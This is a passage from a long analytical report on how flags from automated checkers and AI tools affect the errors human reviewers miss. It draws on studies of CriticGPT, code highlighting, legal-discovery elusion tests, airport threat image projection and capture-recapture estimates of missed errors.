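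CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique but, as the researchers acknowledge, they were not the best programmers available. They also wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

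Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, as Tufano's reviewers started from ChatGPT's. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of unaided contractors, contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own did.

The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false flags. McAleese and colleagues had an unaided baseline, but their headline results don't separate the bugs CriticGPT had caught from those it had missed. Contractors may have added few comments because they stopped searching, or because the remaining bugs were too hard for them to find. The team's high hit rate is good evidence that flags raised the total number of bugs found, an increase that Tufano's experiment did not show. The results may differ because CriticGPT had far more to add. Contractors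 missed many bugs unaided, as the participants in Moher's search missed many targets.

Both experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation, so neither indicates how much a current system would catch.

### Highlighting doubtful code

A simpler kind of flag colours the parts of an AI system's output that are most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of choosing what to colour. Thirty programmers had up to ten minutes to correct each of three faulty pieces of code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. Each programmer saw one piece without highlights, one with highlights on the words and symbols that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on those that earlier programmers had usually changed when correcting the same code.

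The first kind of highlight mostly marked correct code. A model may give a variable's name a low probability because many other names would work equally well. The second kind mostly marked real errors, because it was based on changes made by people who had already fixed the same code. An ordinary tool would have to predict those changes.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need changing |
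|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted code changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other code changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Programmers worked faster with the third display than with the second, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. In the last row, programmers with the better highlights changed less of the unhighlighted code, which does not necessarily mean that they neglected it. The comparison is unequal because the 21% covers all the code, including the faulty parts that the other display would have highlighted. Changing less of the remaining code may also be an improvement, because most of it was correct.

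The study therefore doesn't measure unflagged errors separately. In one of its tasks, Codex's code for converting a number to base 7 added an unwanted zero, and the better highlights marked exactly that character. Deleting it made the code pass every test that programmers could run, but the code would still fail in one unusual case. The same tests determined the accuracy scores, so a programmer who fixed only the highlighted error would get a perfect score.

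### Marks that reassure

Some highlights point to evidence for an answer instead of possible errors in it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw answers with the supporting facts highlighted, and the others saw ordinary step-by-step answers. Students who saw highlights took about 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for the others. They were better at recognising correct answers but worse at recognising wrong ones, identifying only 55% of them.

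This resembles a change of criterion towards accepting answers, as happened when CAD left a mammogram unmarked, except that here the marks themselves were reassuring. Because the students judged each answer as a whole, the results don't show whether they missed errors outside the highlighted facts or failed to question the highlighted facts.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) tested clarifying questions, which an AI system asks the user about a request. These are not flags, but they could also affect which errors people notice. Some of the system's responses contained planted faults. Participants who received questions named the fault in 23% of the responses where it was adjacent to a question and in 37% of those where it was not. Participants who received no questions named it in 38%.

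In the imaging experiments, people usually did best on marked errors and worst on errors away from the marks. Here they did worst on faults next to a question, and on other faults they did about as well as people who had no questions. They also agreed more often with the faulty paragraphs next to a question, perhaps because the question made the system seem careful about that point. The overall difference between people with questions and people without (30% against 38%) could be due to chance, and the gap between faults next to a question and other faults was smaller when the researchers also counted people who only suspected a problem. Still, the result is a reason to check whether such questions reassure people too much. For example, if an AI system asks the engineer which backup to use in step 12 of the database plan, the engineer may focus on the choice of backup and be less likely to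 ask whether the plan should include step 12.

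## Estimating relevant documents left unflagged in legal discovery

Outside experiments with planted errors, nobody knows which errors remain among the unflagged items. Lawyers face the same problem when they search large document collections, and they have developed ways to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed without reading everything.

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to its requests. A large company may have millions of emails and files to search, so many firms use technology-assisted review (TAR). Lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and a classifier learns from those labels and ranks the rest. People then read the top-ranked documents and leave the others largely unread. A high rank therefore works like a flag, and a relevant document with a low rank corresponds to an unflagged error.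 This resembles the first-reader arrangement in radiology, in which people examine only what the software has picked out.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, distinguish two ways of organising the work. With one-time training, lawyers label documents until the classifier is good enough, then use it to choose which documents the reviewers will read. This suits firms that want senior lawyers to do the training and cheaper staff to do the rest. Continuous active learning has no separate training stage. Reviewers read the top-ranked documents in batches, and the classifier learns from each batch and reranks the remaining documents. Both methods require someone to decide when to stop reading.

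### Lawyers who thought they had found most of the documents

An early study of keyword searching, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), showed that searchers can badly misjudge how many relevant documents they have missed. It involved two lawyers who were defending a company in a large lawsuit. They had a database of almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, and said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Two paralegals ran the searches and revised them until the lawyer who had made the request stated in writing that the results were good enough.

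For 40 of these requests, Blair and Maron then randomly sampled unretrieved parts of the database that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they came from. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, with a range from 3% to 79%. The true figures may be lower, because their counts left out any relevant documents in the parts they did not sample.

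The lawyers had seen only the documents that the searches retrieved, 79% of which were relevant. They couldn't see how many other relevant documents used words that nobody had thought to search for. Some documents about an accident called it an "event" or an "unfortunate situation". For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

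The 20% figure comes from one lawsuit and doesn't measure how well a modern classifier performs. But lawyers who use a classifier still see mostly the documents it ranks highly, so they could make the same mistake.

### The elusion test

The usual way to check is to sample the documents that the review set aside. Elusion is the share of these documents that are in fact relevant. Suppose a company has a million documents. Its reviewers read the 100,000 that the classifier ranks highest, find 40,000 relevant ones, and set aside the other 900,000. The test has five steps:

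1. Draw a random sample from the set-aside documents, in this case 1,500.
2. Have someone read the sample and count the relevant documents. Suppose there are 15.
3. Divide to get the elusion: 15 / 1,500 = 1%.
4. Scale up to all the set-aside documents: 1% of 900,000 is 9,000 missed documents.
5. Calculate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found: 40,000 / (40,000 + 9,000) = 82%.

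Another sample of 1,500 might have contained 10 relevant documents or 20. The 95% confidence interval for elusion is 0.56% to 1.64%, or about 5,000 to 14,800 missed documents, so recall could be between 73% and 89%.

Lawyers often choose a sample size by its margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that this makes estimates of recall look more precise than they are. With a sample of 1,500, the margin of error for the share of unflagged documents that are relevant is at most 2.5 percentage points, but the interval for recall in this example is 16 points wide. A sample four times as large, with the same share relevant, would narrow that interval to about 78% to 85%.

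### When the sample contains no relevant documents

If none of the 1,500 sampled documents is relevant, the best estimate is that the review missed nothing, but the unsampled documents could still include a few relevant ones. If a share p of the set-aside documents is relevant, the chance that a sample of n contains no relevant documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% bound on elusion is about 3/n.

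For a sample of 1,500, the bound is 0.2%, or 1,800 documents, so recall is at least about 96%. For a sample of 300, the bound is 1%, or 9,000 documents, so finding no relevant documents in the sample can't rule out a recall of 82%, the same figure as in the example with 15 relevant documents.

### Why low elusion can hide low recall

An elusion of 1% can go with high or low recall, depending on how many relevant documents the review found. If it missed 9,000, recall is about 82% if it found 40,000 but only 10% if it found 1,000. In the second case, even a sample of 1,500 unflagged documents with no relevant ones would show only that recall was probably at least about 36%.

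Elusion is bound to be low when relevant documents are rare. Blair and Maron report that for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant. If 400 of 40,000 documents are relevant to a request and a search finds 80 of them, 320 remain among the nearly 40,000 left unflagged. Elusion is then 0.8%, but recall is 20%. Setting documents aside at random would give an elusion of 1%, which is only slightly worse.

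*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (2020) discusses the same problem in medicine and other sciences, where researchers screen thousands of articles to find every relevant study. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen point out that a good ranking can make low elusion, the proportion of unread documents that are relevant, more misleading. Reviewers can stop sooner and leave more documents unread, so the same elusion means they have missed more relevant ones.

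### Mistakes by the people who read the sample

The calculation so far assumes that the people who read the sample recognise every relevant document in it. If they recognise only 70%, the 15 they found imply that there are about 21 in the sample and nearly 12,900 among all the set-aside documents. Estimated recall then falls from 82% to 76%.

Reviewers could plausibly recognize 70% of relevant documents when only one document in 100 is relevant. People found about the same share of equally rare targets in Wolfe's visual search experiments, though reading documents is a different task.

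Marking irrelevant documents as relevant can matter even more than missing relevant ones. If readers make this mistake with 1% of irrelevant documents, they will report about 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 that contains none. Lawyers should have someone check the sample documents marked relevant, since a few errors among them can change the estimate by thousands of documents.

The main review's count of relevant documents may also be wrong. Reviewers may have marked irrelevant documents as relevant, or read relevant ones and rejected them. An elusion test of the unread documents detects neither mistake.

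### The validation protocol in the Broiler Chicken case

A court order in an American price-fixing case deals with several of these problems. Durkin (2023), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, summarises the dispute: buyers of chicken meat accused producers of conspiring to raise prices. In an earlier order in the same case, Gilbert (2018), the magistrate judge, set out how each side had to check its review. If it used TAR, it had to draw three random samples:

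- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 documents that people had read and rejected
- 2,000 documents that the TAR process had excluded from human review

It then had to mix these 3,000 documents together and give them to a lawyer who knew the case well. The lawyer judged each one without knowing which group it came from or any earlier decision about it.

Here is how the protocol might work out for the company with a million documents:

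| Group | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 40,000 | 450 of 500 | 36,000 |
| Read and rejected | 60,000 | 15 of 500 | 1,800 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 9,000 |

Estimated recall is 36,000 / 46,800, or 77%. The simple elusion test gave 82% because it counted all 40,000 documents as relevant and left out the 60,000 that people had rejected.

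Blind review matters because experts who know that the classifier ranked a document low may be less willing to call it relevant. Mammography readers similarly took the absence of a mark as evidence that a patient was healthy. In the elusion test, such a bias would make the review look more complete than it was. Mixing the samples also makes relevant documents less rare, so the expert is less likely to miss them. In this example, 16% of the mixed documents are relevant, compared with 1% of the unread ones alone.

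Blinding also limits bias from self-interest, since the expert works for the side whose review is being tested. That side must give its opponent any relevant documents in the sample that it hadn't already handed over, unless they are legally privileged. But the opponent doesn't receive the documents the expert judged irrelevant, so it can't easily find out how many relevant ones the expert missed.

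Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but does not prove the review was good. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what others contain. A review with 80% recall could still have missed an email that would decide the case. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) similarly criticizes recall targets for treating all relevant items as equally valuable.

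The estimate also covers only documents that entered the review. If a keyword search had already removed relevant documents, as happened to the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, this protocol would not detect that they were missing.

### Deciding when to stop

With continuous active learning, reviewers may want to test for missed documents several times and stop as soon as a test succeeds. Lewis and colleagues explain that this is misleading because each test can succeed by luck, so reviewers who keep testing until one succeeds are likely to stop on a lucky sample.

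One common rule is to stop when a random sample of the unread documents contains no relevant ones. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none. If reviewers test ten fresh samples, and their work between tests barely changes that percentage, the chance that at least one sample contains no relevant documents is 40%.

Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this problem. Before the main review, lawyers take a random sample of the collection and identify the relevant documents in it. The main reviewers work without using this sample, and they stop when they have come across a certain number of its relevant documents. To have 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the numbers are:

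| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

In the first row, if the review had found only 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it had found all 14 in the sample would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. The required share is well above 80% in small samples because luck affects them more. The lawyers choose the number before the review starts, so they can't stop early because of one lucky test.

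A small sample may take little work to prepare but add much more work later in the review. If one of the 14 relevant documents in the sample is unusual and the classifier ranks it near the bottom, reviewers may have to read most of the collection to reach it. In simulations with news articles, Lewis and colleagues found that larger samples usually reduced the total work. For one topic, the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30.

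In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method, reviewers use the classifier until they seem to have found nearly all the relevant documents, then read the rest in random order. After each document, they calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant ones if recall were still below their target. They stop when that probability drops below 5%.

Confirming that reviewers have reached their target can take a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. One test collection had 5,999 articles, of which 47 were relevant. When reviewers had found 45, they had passed the 95% target, but 5,029 articles remained and they could not know that only two were relevant. To rule out three or more, they would have to read about 3,200 of the remaining articles at random without finding a relevant one.

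The researchers compared their method with simpler rules on 21 collections, aiming for 95% recall:

| Rule | Missed the target | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 50 irrelevant articles in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Random sampling with the statistical test | 3% | 15% |

The statistical rule is much safer but saves much less work. It also involves repeated tests, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge they did not formally correct for this. Their simulations suggest that the effect is small, since the rule stopped too early at about the rate it was designed to allow. Lewis and colleagues' rule has a firmer mathematical basis, but lawyers have to prepare its sample in advance.

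Readers of many published reviews can't judge the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 research reviews that used software to exclude articles without anyone reading them, and 57 did not state how the reviewers decided when to stop screening.

### Reviews by language models

A language model can judge documents without training on labelled examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an early test of GPT-4 in a real legal matter, based its prompt on the written instructions that lawyers already prepare for human reviewers. The elusion test works the same way with a language model, because it needs only a random sample of the unflagged documents.

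In the most detailed recent example, the law firm Redgrave tested aiR, Relativity's language-model tool, on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. Keeling writes in *Results Are In* that his team deliberately chose a difficult set. They compared aiR with an ordinary review, which Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* says was done by 24 people using active-learning software. An expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, aiR had a recall of 88% and the ordinary review 64%.

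Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that this comparison combines two differences. In the ordinary review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a human reviewer agreed that it was relevant. With aiR, the software's decision was enough. They used the same data to compare both tools under each rule:

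| Recall | Software decides | Human reviewer must agree |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Active learning | 97% | 64% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the active-learning software had passed 76% of all the documents to reviewers. The published precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) implies that aiR selected only about 22%. But Cormack and Grossman find that when the tools select the same number of documents, the difference in recall is within the margin of error. They also recommend their own active-learning methods, which they argue perform as well or better, so an independent comparison would be useful.

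Sampling only unread documents misses the relevant ones that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. In these data, the active-learning software passed about 71 of the 73 documents that the expert judged relevant to human reviewers, who rejected 24 of them. The software set aside only about two. A simple elusion test that trusted the reviewers' decisions would have put recall at about 98%, not 64%. The Broiler Chicken protocol would have detected the error because it also samples documents that reviewers rejected.

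It is less clear how many of those 24 decisions were mistakes, because the reviewers and the expert disagreed about what counted as relevant. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had accepted. Such disagreement is common, as Cormack and Grossman show with examples from earlier cases. Recall measured against one expert therefore partly reflects how closely reviewers share that expert's interpretation. Chance also matters with only 73 relevant documents, and the 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the ordinary review.

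Elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, was about 1% for aiR and 3% for the ordinary review. Both reviews would have looked good on that measure alone, even though the ordinary review had missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

Other tests of language models do not sample the rejected documents. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), the best setup found 84% of 316 relevant articles while keeping 57% of all the articles for people to read. But researchers had checked relevance only for articles that had advanced to a full reading in the original review. If the original review and the model had both missed another 50 relevant articles, the model would have found 72% of the relevant articles.

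Some lawyers remain cautious about using language models for the final decision. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (LegalTech News, 2026) predicted that these models would not replace most ordinary relevance review that year, but that lawyers would use them widely for related work.

### Why one generated text is different

A language model that sorts existing documents is easier to test than one that writes a new document. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the statistics used in TAR depend on three conditions:

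- There is a fixed set of documents to classify.
- People can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost.
- The standard for success is itself a rate, such as 80% recall.

A generated legal brief may meet none of these conditions. It is a single text rather than a sample from a fixed collection, and checking it properly may take as much work as writing it. A low average error rate may not be good enough, because one invented court case can be a serious failure.

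Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document. This seems too strong for errors in what the document contains. The database plan has a fixed set of steps, so an engineer could sample the unflagged ones. If the engineer reads 15 of 35 unflagged steps and finds no fault, as many as four of the other 20 could still be faulty, since a sample of that size would have a 9% chance of missing all four. Reading more steps would reduce this uncertainty, but the plan is so short that the engineer might as well read them all.

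Sampling becomes practical when a company has many plans from the same AI system. In 250 plans, the checker would leave about 8,650 steps unflagged, and a random sample of 1,500 of them would contain about 17 faulty steps, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the checker misses faults. An engineer could not use this estimate to determine whether the next plan contains a fault, and it could become outdated when the company changes the AI system or uses the system for a different kind of task.

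Missing steps are harder to estimate, even with thousands of plans, because an engineer can sample the steps a plan contains but not a backup step the AI system never wrote. Williams points out that nothing in a generated text shows what is absent, and that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. For the database plan, an engineer would have to work out independently what a safe migration requires and compare the result with the plan.

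## Estimating missed errors with planted errors and independent reviewers

An elusion sample reveals only the errors that its reader notices, however large the sample is. Suppose a company has an engineer check a sample of the steps in its database plans that an automated checker did not flag. If the engineer overlooks any faults in the sample, the company will underestimate how many the checker missed.

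The company needs to know how often the engineer recognises a fault. It can plant faults and count how many the engineer finds, or have two people review the same work separately and compare their findings.

### Error seeding in software

In 1972, Mills proposed planting errors in software, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Suppose a tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs, or 75%, along with 30 real ones. If the tester finds real bugs at the same rate, the program has 30 / 0.75 = 40 real bugs, and 10 remain undiscovered.

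Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. If the tester in this example found only half of the real bugs, 30 of 60 would remain, three times the estimate. Briand and colleagues report this objection but give no figure for how much easier planted bugs are to find.

Reusing old mistakes can make planted errors more realistic. For experiments at NASA, researchers put back defects that had been found later in development. A company could do the same with faults that its checker and engineers once missed, but this leaves out any kind of fault that nobody has noticed.

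Planting errors also works for missing steps, which sampling can't find. The company can delete the backup step from a sound plan and see whether the engineer notices, much as Litvak deleted information from psychology papers.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

The largest body of data on planted errors comes from airports. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The airport version, called threat image projection, works like this:

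1. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item to the image of a real passenger's bag. It does this for 1% to 4% of bags.
2. The security officer, called a screener, searches the image and presses a button if anything looks suspicious.
3. A message tells the screener whether the item was planted. If the screener doesn't respond in time, another message says that they missed one.
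4. After finding a planted item, the screener examines the bag again without it. If the system had planted nothing, staff inspect the bag itself.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real banned items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

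Screeners found about 90% of planted items on average, but only 79% of the items in covert tests. An airport that relied on the planted items alone would estimate its miss rate at about 10%, while the covert tests suggest 21%. The miss rate for real smugglers may differ from 21%, because the airport's own staff chose the covert test items and where to hide them.

Some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that about a third either had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scenario. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then had 83 other screeners search the same images. Items that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were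 slightly easier to find. Without them, the airport's miss rate on planted images would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

If the airport in Buser's study was similar, these flaws explain little of the study's gap between planted and real items. Screeners may also have recognised planted items they had seen before, since the airport was only sure to replace at least 10% of the images each year, or the covert tests may have been harder.

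Measuring individual screeners' performance reliably takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This number rose to 189 as average scores increased, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from poor ones.

Planting errors also changes the performance it measures. Airports use it partly to make threats less rare, because people miss rare targets more often. In the database plans, about 1.2% of unflagged steps are faulty, and one planted fault per plan would raise this to about 4%. Engineers might then find more of the real faults, but the company couldn't assume this would last after it stopped planting.

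### Planting errors where there is no flag

Measuring how often reviewers miss unflagged errors requires some planted errors that are also unflagged. Suppose a company plants 50 faults at random and its checker flags 40. If engineers find 90% of the flagged faults and 25% of the others, they find about 77% overall. From that overall rate, the company might conclude that engineers miss 23% of unflagged faults, when they miss 75%.

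The company should therefore run the checker on its planted faults and keep planting more until it has missed enough of them. Hiding the flags on faults the checker caught would be quicker, but those faults are probably easier for people to find too, so engineers would find a larger share of them than of the checker's real misses.

A precise estimate may require many planted faults. If engineers find 10 of 40 unflagged planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 13% to 41%. If they have also found 20 real unflagged faults, the best estimate of the total is 80, but it could be from about 50 to 160.

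### Overlap between two reviewers

Comparing two reviewers' findings avoids having to invent realistic errors. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. In a review, the errors Ana finds are like the marked animals, and Ben's list is like the next catch.

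Suppose Ana finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's 12, so his detection rate seems to be 50%. If his 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. In general, if two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together they have found 16 different errors, so an estimated four remain.

Ana and Ben must review the same version without seeing each other's comments, and someone has to decide which entries on their lists describe the same error. False alarms also distort the result. If each of them had also reported two problems that weren't real, the estimate would be 14 × 12 / 6 = 28.

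The hardest condition to meet is that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose there are eight errors, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of four of them and no chance of finding the others. On average, each reviewer finds two errors and both find one of the same errors, which gives an estimate of four. The estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer can find.

### How shared flags spoil the estimate

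Flags make some errors much easier to find than others, and they do so for both reviewers at once. Take a case with 20 errors, 12 of them flagged. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each flagged error and a 25% chance of finding each unflagged one. The average counts are:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Found by each reviewer | 10.8 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
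| Found by both | 9.72 | 0.50 | 10.22 |
| Found by at least one | 11.88 | 3.50 | 15.38 |
| Estimated total | 12 | 8 | 16.0 |

The pooled estimate in the last column is 12.8 × 12.8 / 10.22, or about 16. The reviewers have found 15.4 errors, so fewer than one appears to remain, when between four and five actually do. Their lists overlap so much because the flags led them to the same errors, not because they copied from each other.

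The size of the bias depends on how closely the two reviewers' chances of finding each error rise and fall together:

estimate ≈ true total × (Ana's average rate × Ben's average rate) / average of (Ana's rate × Ben's rate)

In the example, this is 20 × (0.64 × 0.64) / 0.511, or about 16 again. If Ben finds every error equally often, the bias disappears, even if Ana's rates vary widely. This is a reason to have one of the two reviewers work without flags. If Ben did so and found 60% of the errors that the software flagged and 35% of the others, the estimate would be about 17.8. It would still be too low, because the errors that the software misses are harder for him to find too.

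Estimating the two groups separately gives exactly 12 and 8 from the average counts in the table, but the estimate for the unflagged group is unreliable in practice. Real counts are whole numbers, and the number of unflagged errors that both reviewers find averages only 0.5. There is a 60% chance that they find none in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. When they find at least one in common, the estimate for the unflagged group averages only about 5.4.

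A version by Chapman for small samples always gives an answer:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If each reviewer finds two unflagged errors, Chapman's version gives an estimate of 8 when they share none but only 3.5 when they share one. Over many repetitions of the example, the estimate averages about 5, still well below 8.

Combining many cases makes the estimate more precise. Across 100 cases like this one, the reviewers would find about 50 of the same unflagged errors, and the estimate would usually be within about 20% of the true 800. This assumes that all the unflagged errors are equally hard to find. If some are harder than others, the estimate will be too low no matter how many cases the company combines.

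### Results from software inspections

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on inspections by NASA software professionals, who had searched documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They had no automated flags. Six to eight people had inspected each document separately, so the researchers could form every possible team of two, three or more and compare the team's estimate with the true number. These are the median errors for three of the estimation methods:

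| Method assumes that | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Defects and inspectors are all alike | −36% | −28% |
| Only inspectors differ | −45% | −34% |
| Only defects differ | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the method in the middle row is the n₁n₂/m formula. An error of −45% means that it would typically estimate about 16 defects in a document that has 29. Some other methods had smaller median errors but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, including one that was 15 times the true number.

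Briand and colleagues conclude that no method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommend the method in the last row, which accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

They also tried to correct the estimates by multiplying them by a constant based on the errors for other documents. This removed most of the bias on average, but it left the estimates for some documents too low and pushed others too high. A constant would be no more reliable for flagged review. It would have to be 1.25 in the example with 20 errors, but would change with the flag coverage and with how much reviewers relied on the flags.

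Another approach is to group errors by how easy they are to find. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for language errors in a text. Separating out the errors that more than 40% of readers found improved the estimate, although it was still too low. Separating out those that only one reader found made it too high. In flagged review, the flags group the errors before anyone starts reading, so nobody has to choose a cutoff afterwards.

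The method may still be useful for deciding whether to reinspect something. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) describe a team that finds 20 of 30 defects when its company requires 57%. If the team wrongly estimates only 24 defects in total, it will think it has found 83% instead of 67%, but both figures meet the requirement. In their simulations of two-person inspections, Chapman's version of the method was the best basis for this decision and did better than never reinspecting.

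But never inspecting twice is a low standard to beat, and an estimate that is too low always makes the work look more complete than it is. In the example with shared flags, the two reviewers found 77% of the errors, but they would conclude from the pooled estimate that they had found 96%. If their company required 90%, they would stop too soon.

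## Changing when and how flags are shown

If reviewers miss too many unflagged errors, a company can change when or how it shows the flags without changing the checker. Researchers have tried delaying the flags, showing them only on request, warning people about them, and replacing all-or-nothing marks with scores or messages. A company can also keep the display as it is and reserve some reviewing time for unflagged items.

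### Delayed and on-demand flags

Kunar compared a concurrent display with an on-demand display in one experiment and with a second-reader display in another. Each experiment had 20 volunteers, who searched 1,000 mammograms with each kind of display. Of the 1,000 images, 100 contained a mass. The software correctly boxed 60 of these masses, put a box in the wrong place for 20 and showed no box for the other 20. It also put a box on a quarter of the images without a mass.

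| | On-demand, compared with concurrent | Second-reader, compared with concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, correct box | More | More (11% against 6%) |
| Misses, box in the wrong place | No significant difference | Fewer |
| Misses, no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Misses overall | More (32% against 26%) | Fewer (21% against 29%) |
| False alarms | Fewer (17% against 30%) | No significant difference |

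With the on-demand display, volunteers checked the flags on only 34% of images. They checked about as often whether or not there was a mass, so they don't seem to have saved their requests for the images where help mattered most. The low rate of checking probably explains both the extra misses and the drop in false alarms, since volunteers who didn't see the flags couldn't be helped by correct ones or misled by wrong ones. When volunteers did check, wrong flags caused more false alarms than in the concurrent display.

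Some of these volunteers may not have been trying very hard, since many answered within a fifth of a second, which is too fast for a real search. Kunar discarded those answers and told people in the second experiment to take their time. The miss rate was 21% with the second-reader display and 32% with the on-demand display, but the new instruction may account for part of that difference.

The second-reader display did best when a box was in the wrong place. Kunar suggests that some volunteers overlooked the mass, then saw the box and changed their answer to "present" because they trusted the software, which would count as a hit even though they never found the mass. But if this happened often, the display should also have produced more false alarms on images with a false box, and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that volunteers sometimes found the mass before the box could distract them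 and then kept their answer. They spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first look and only 0.52 seconds on the second, so few can have searched again.

The second-reader display made no clear difference when there was no box. It therefore does little to prevent the more worrying misses in mammography, those of unmarked cancers, where the 2004 study found its biggest losses.

Kunar recommends second-reader display as the default for all clinics, but its advantage over concurrent display depends on how many errors the software marks correctly. With second-reader display, detection was 5 percentage points lower for correctly boxed masses. For the other masses it was higher, by about 28 points if the published averages weight every mass equally, or about 15 if they weight each of the three kinds of mass equally. At those rates, the gain outweighs the loss only if the software correctly marks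 less than about 85% of errors, or 74% on the smaller estimate. With a better checker, concurrent display might lead to fewer misses in total. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because people would probably also rely more heavily on a better checker.

### A less thorough first search

People search less of an image if they know that flags will follow, which is a possible drawback of second-reader displays. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) report this finding in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* Their 52 volunteers looked for clusters of tiny calcium specks in synthetic images, both with a second-reader display and with no flags.

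The volunteers found more of the flagged clusters with the display than without it, but the number of unflagged clusters they found did not differ significantly. The second result is somewhat reassuring, but the test was probably weak. In a later experiment with the same images and set-up, only four of the 40 clusters in each set were unflagged. If the first experiment used the same number, it could easily have failed to detect a loss of several percentage points.

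Kunar argues that the mammogram results count against this worry, because people missed fewer masses with the second-reader display than with a concurrent one. However, Du-Crow and colleagues compared the second-reader display with no flags. A second-reader display could be better than a concurrent one and still leave people worse at finding unflagged errors than they would be without software.

A company can stop reviewers from dropping a correct first answer by allowing flags only to add to the first judgment, the rule Ciatto and colleagues used in their scoring. This rule doesn't prevent a careless first search. The company could also withhold flags from a random share of cases without telling reviewers in advance which ones, though these experiments did not test that. Reviewers could then no longer count on the software to catch what they overlooked, and the company could measure how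 well they do without flags. The drawback is that reviewers would miss some errors in those cases that the software had flagged.

### Asking about one place at a time

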